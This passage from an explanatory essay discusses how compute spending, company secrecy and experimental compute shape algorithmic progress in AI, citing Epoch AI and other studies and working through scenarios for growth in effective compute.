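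Spending on computing has historically risen as computation became cheaper. The price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. Yet spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share didn't keep rising after that, so this effect can weaken.

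Smaller developers may also wait longer for new methods than the simplest model of diffusion implies. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. When a company keeps an improvement secret, it gets the performance effect at once, and others get access only when they rediscover the method, hire someone who knows it or learn of it through a leak.

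### The compute needed to find better methods

The MIT projection suggested in 2020 that researchers may need large amounts of compute to find better methods. If so, gains from compute and gains from efficiency can't be cleanly separated, and a developer who stopped buying compute would also lose some future gains in efficiency.

Company spending supports this objection. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $200 million to $500 million, it accounted for 4% to 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year. For earlier models such as GPT-3, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumes that the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. That ratio is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 2024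 figures, because a year's research covers several models. OpenAI evidently considered the experiments worth their price, but its spending does not show how much slower progress would have been with half as many.

A team at the University of Chicago looked for more direct evidence in past research and small tests. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, they report that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on LSTMs and transformers support this finding. In their summary of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they estimate that the gains that do not depend on scale are less than tenfold overall, and make up under 10% of the total improvement extrapolated to 2025. They suggest that much of what looks like algorithmic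 progress may be due to growing compute.

However, a method that saves the most compute in large runs can be discovered without one. OpenAI estimated that training the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of the compute for AlphaGo Zero in the same year. Even if the researchers used 100 times as much on trial runs, the total would have been about 0.5% of AlphaGo Zero's. The optimiser Adam, which preceded AdamW, took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days. Muon was also shown to work on a small model first.

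Small experiments can also be enough if the benefit grows predictably with scale. In a forum discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a commenter replying to the Chicago team argued that careful researchers could in principle forecast a large gain at full scale from a method that gives no gain, or even a loss, in small tests. The commenter conceded that the methods companies now keep secret are probably harder to predict in this way. Outsiders cannot check this, and ideas that were cheap to test may be overrepresented among the published examples. Epoch AI gave the need for experiments as one reason OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5, which suggests that experiments do matter for post-training.

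Any forecast in which compute grows more slowly depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Lohn and Musser advised governments to invest more in training researchers, partly because they expected better algorithms to take over from growing compute. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to make new algorithms harder to find. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in compute drops to twofold and efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute still grows sixfold a year. If slower growth in the compute available for experiments also cuts the efficiency gain to 1.5-fold, effective compute grows only threefold.
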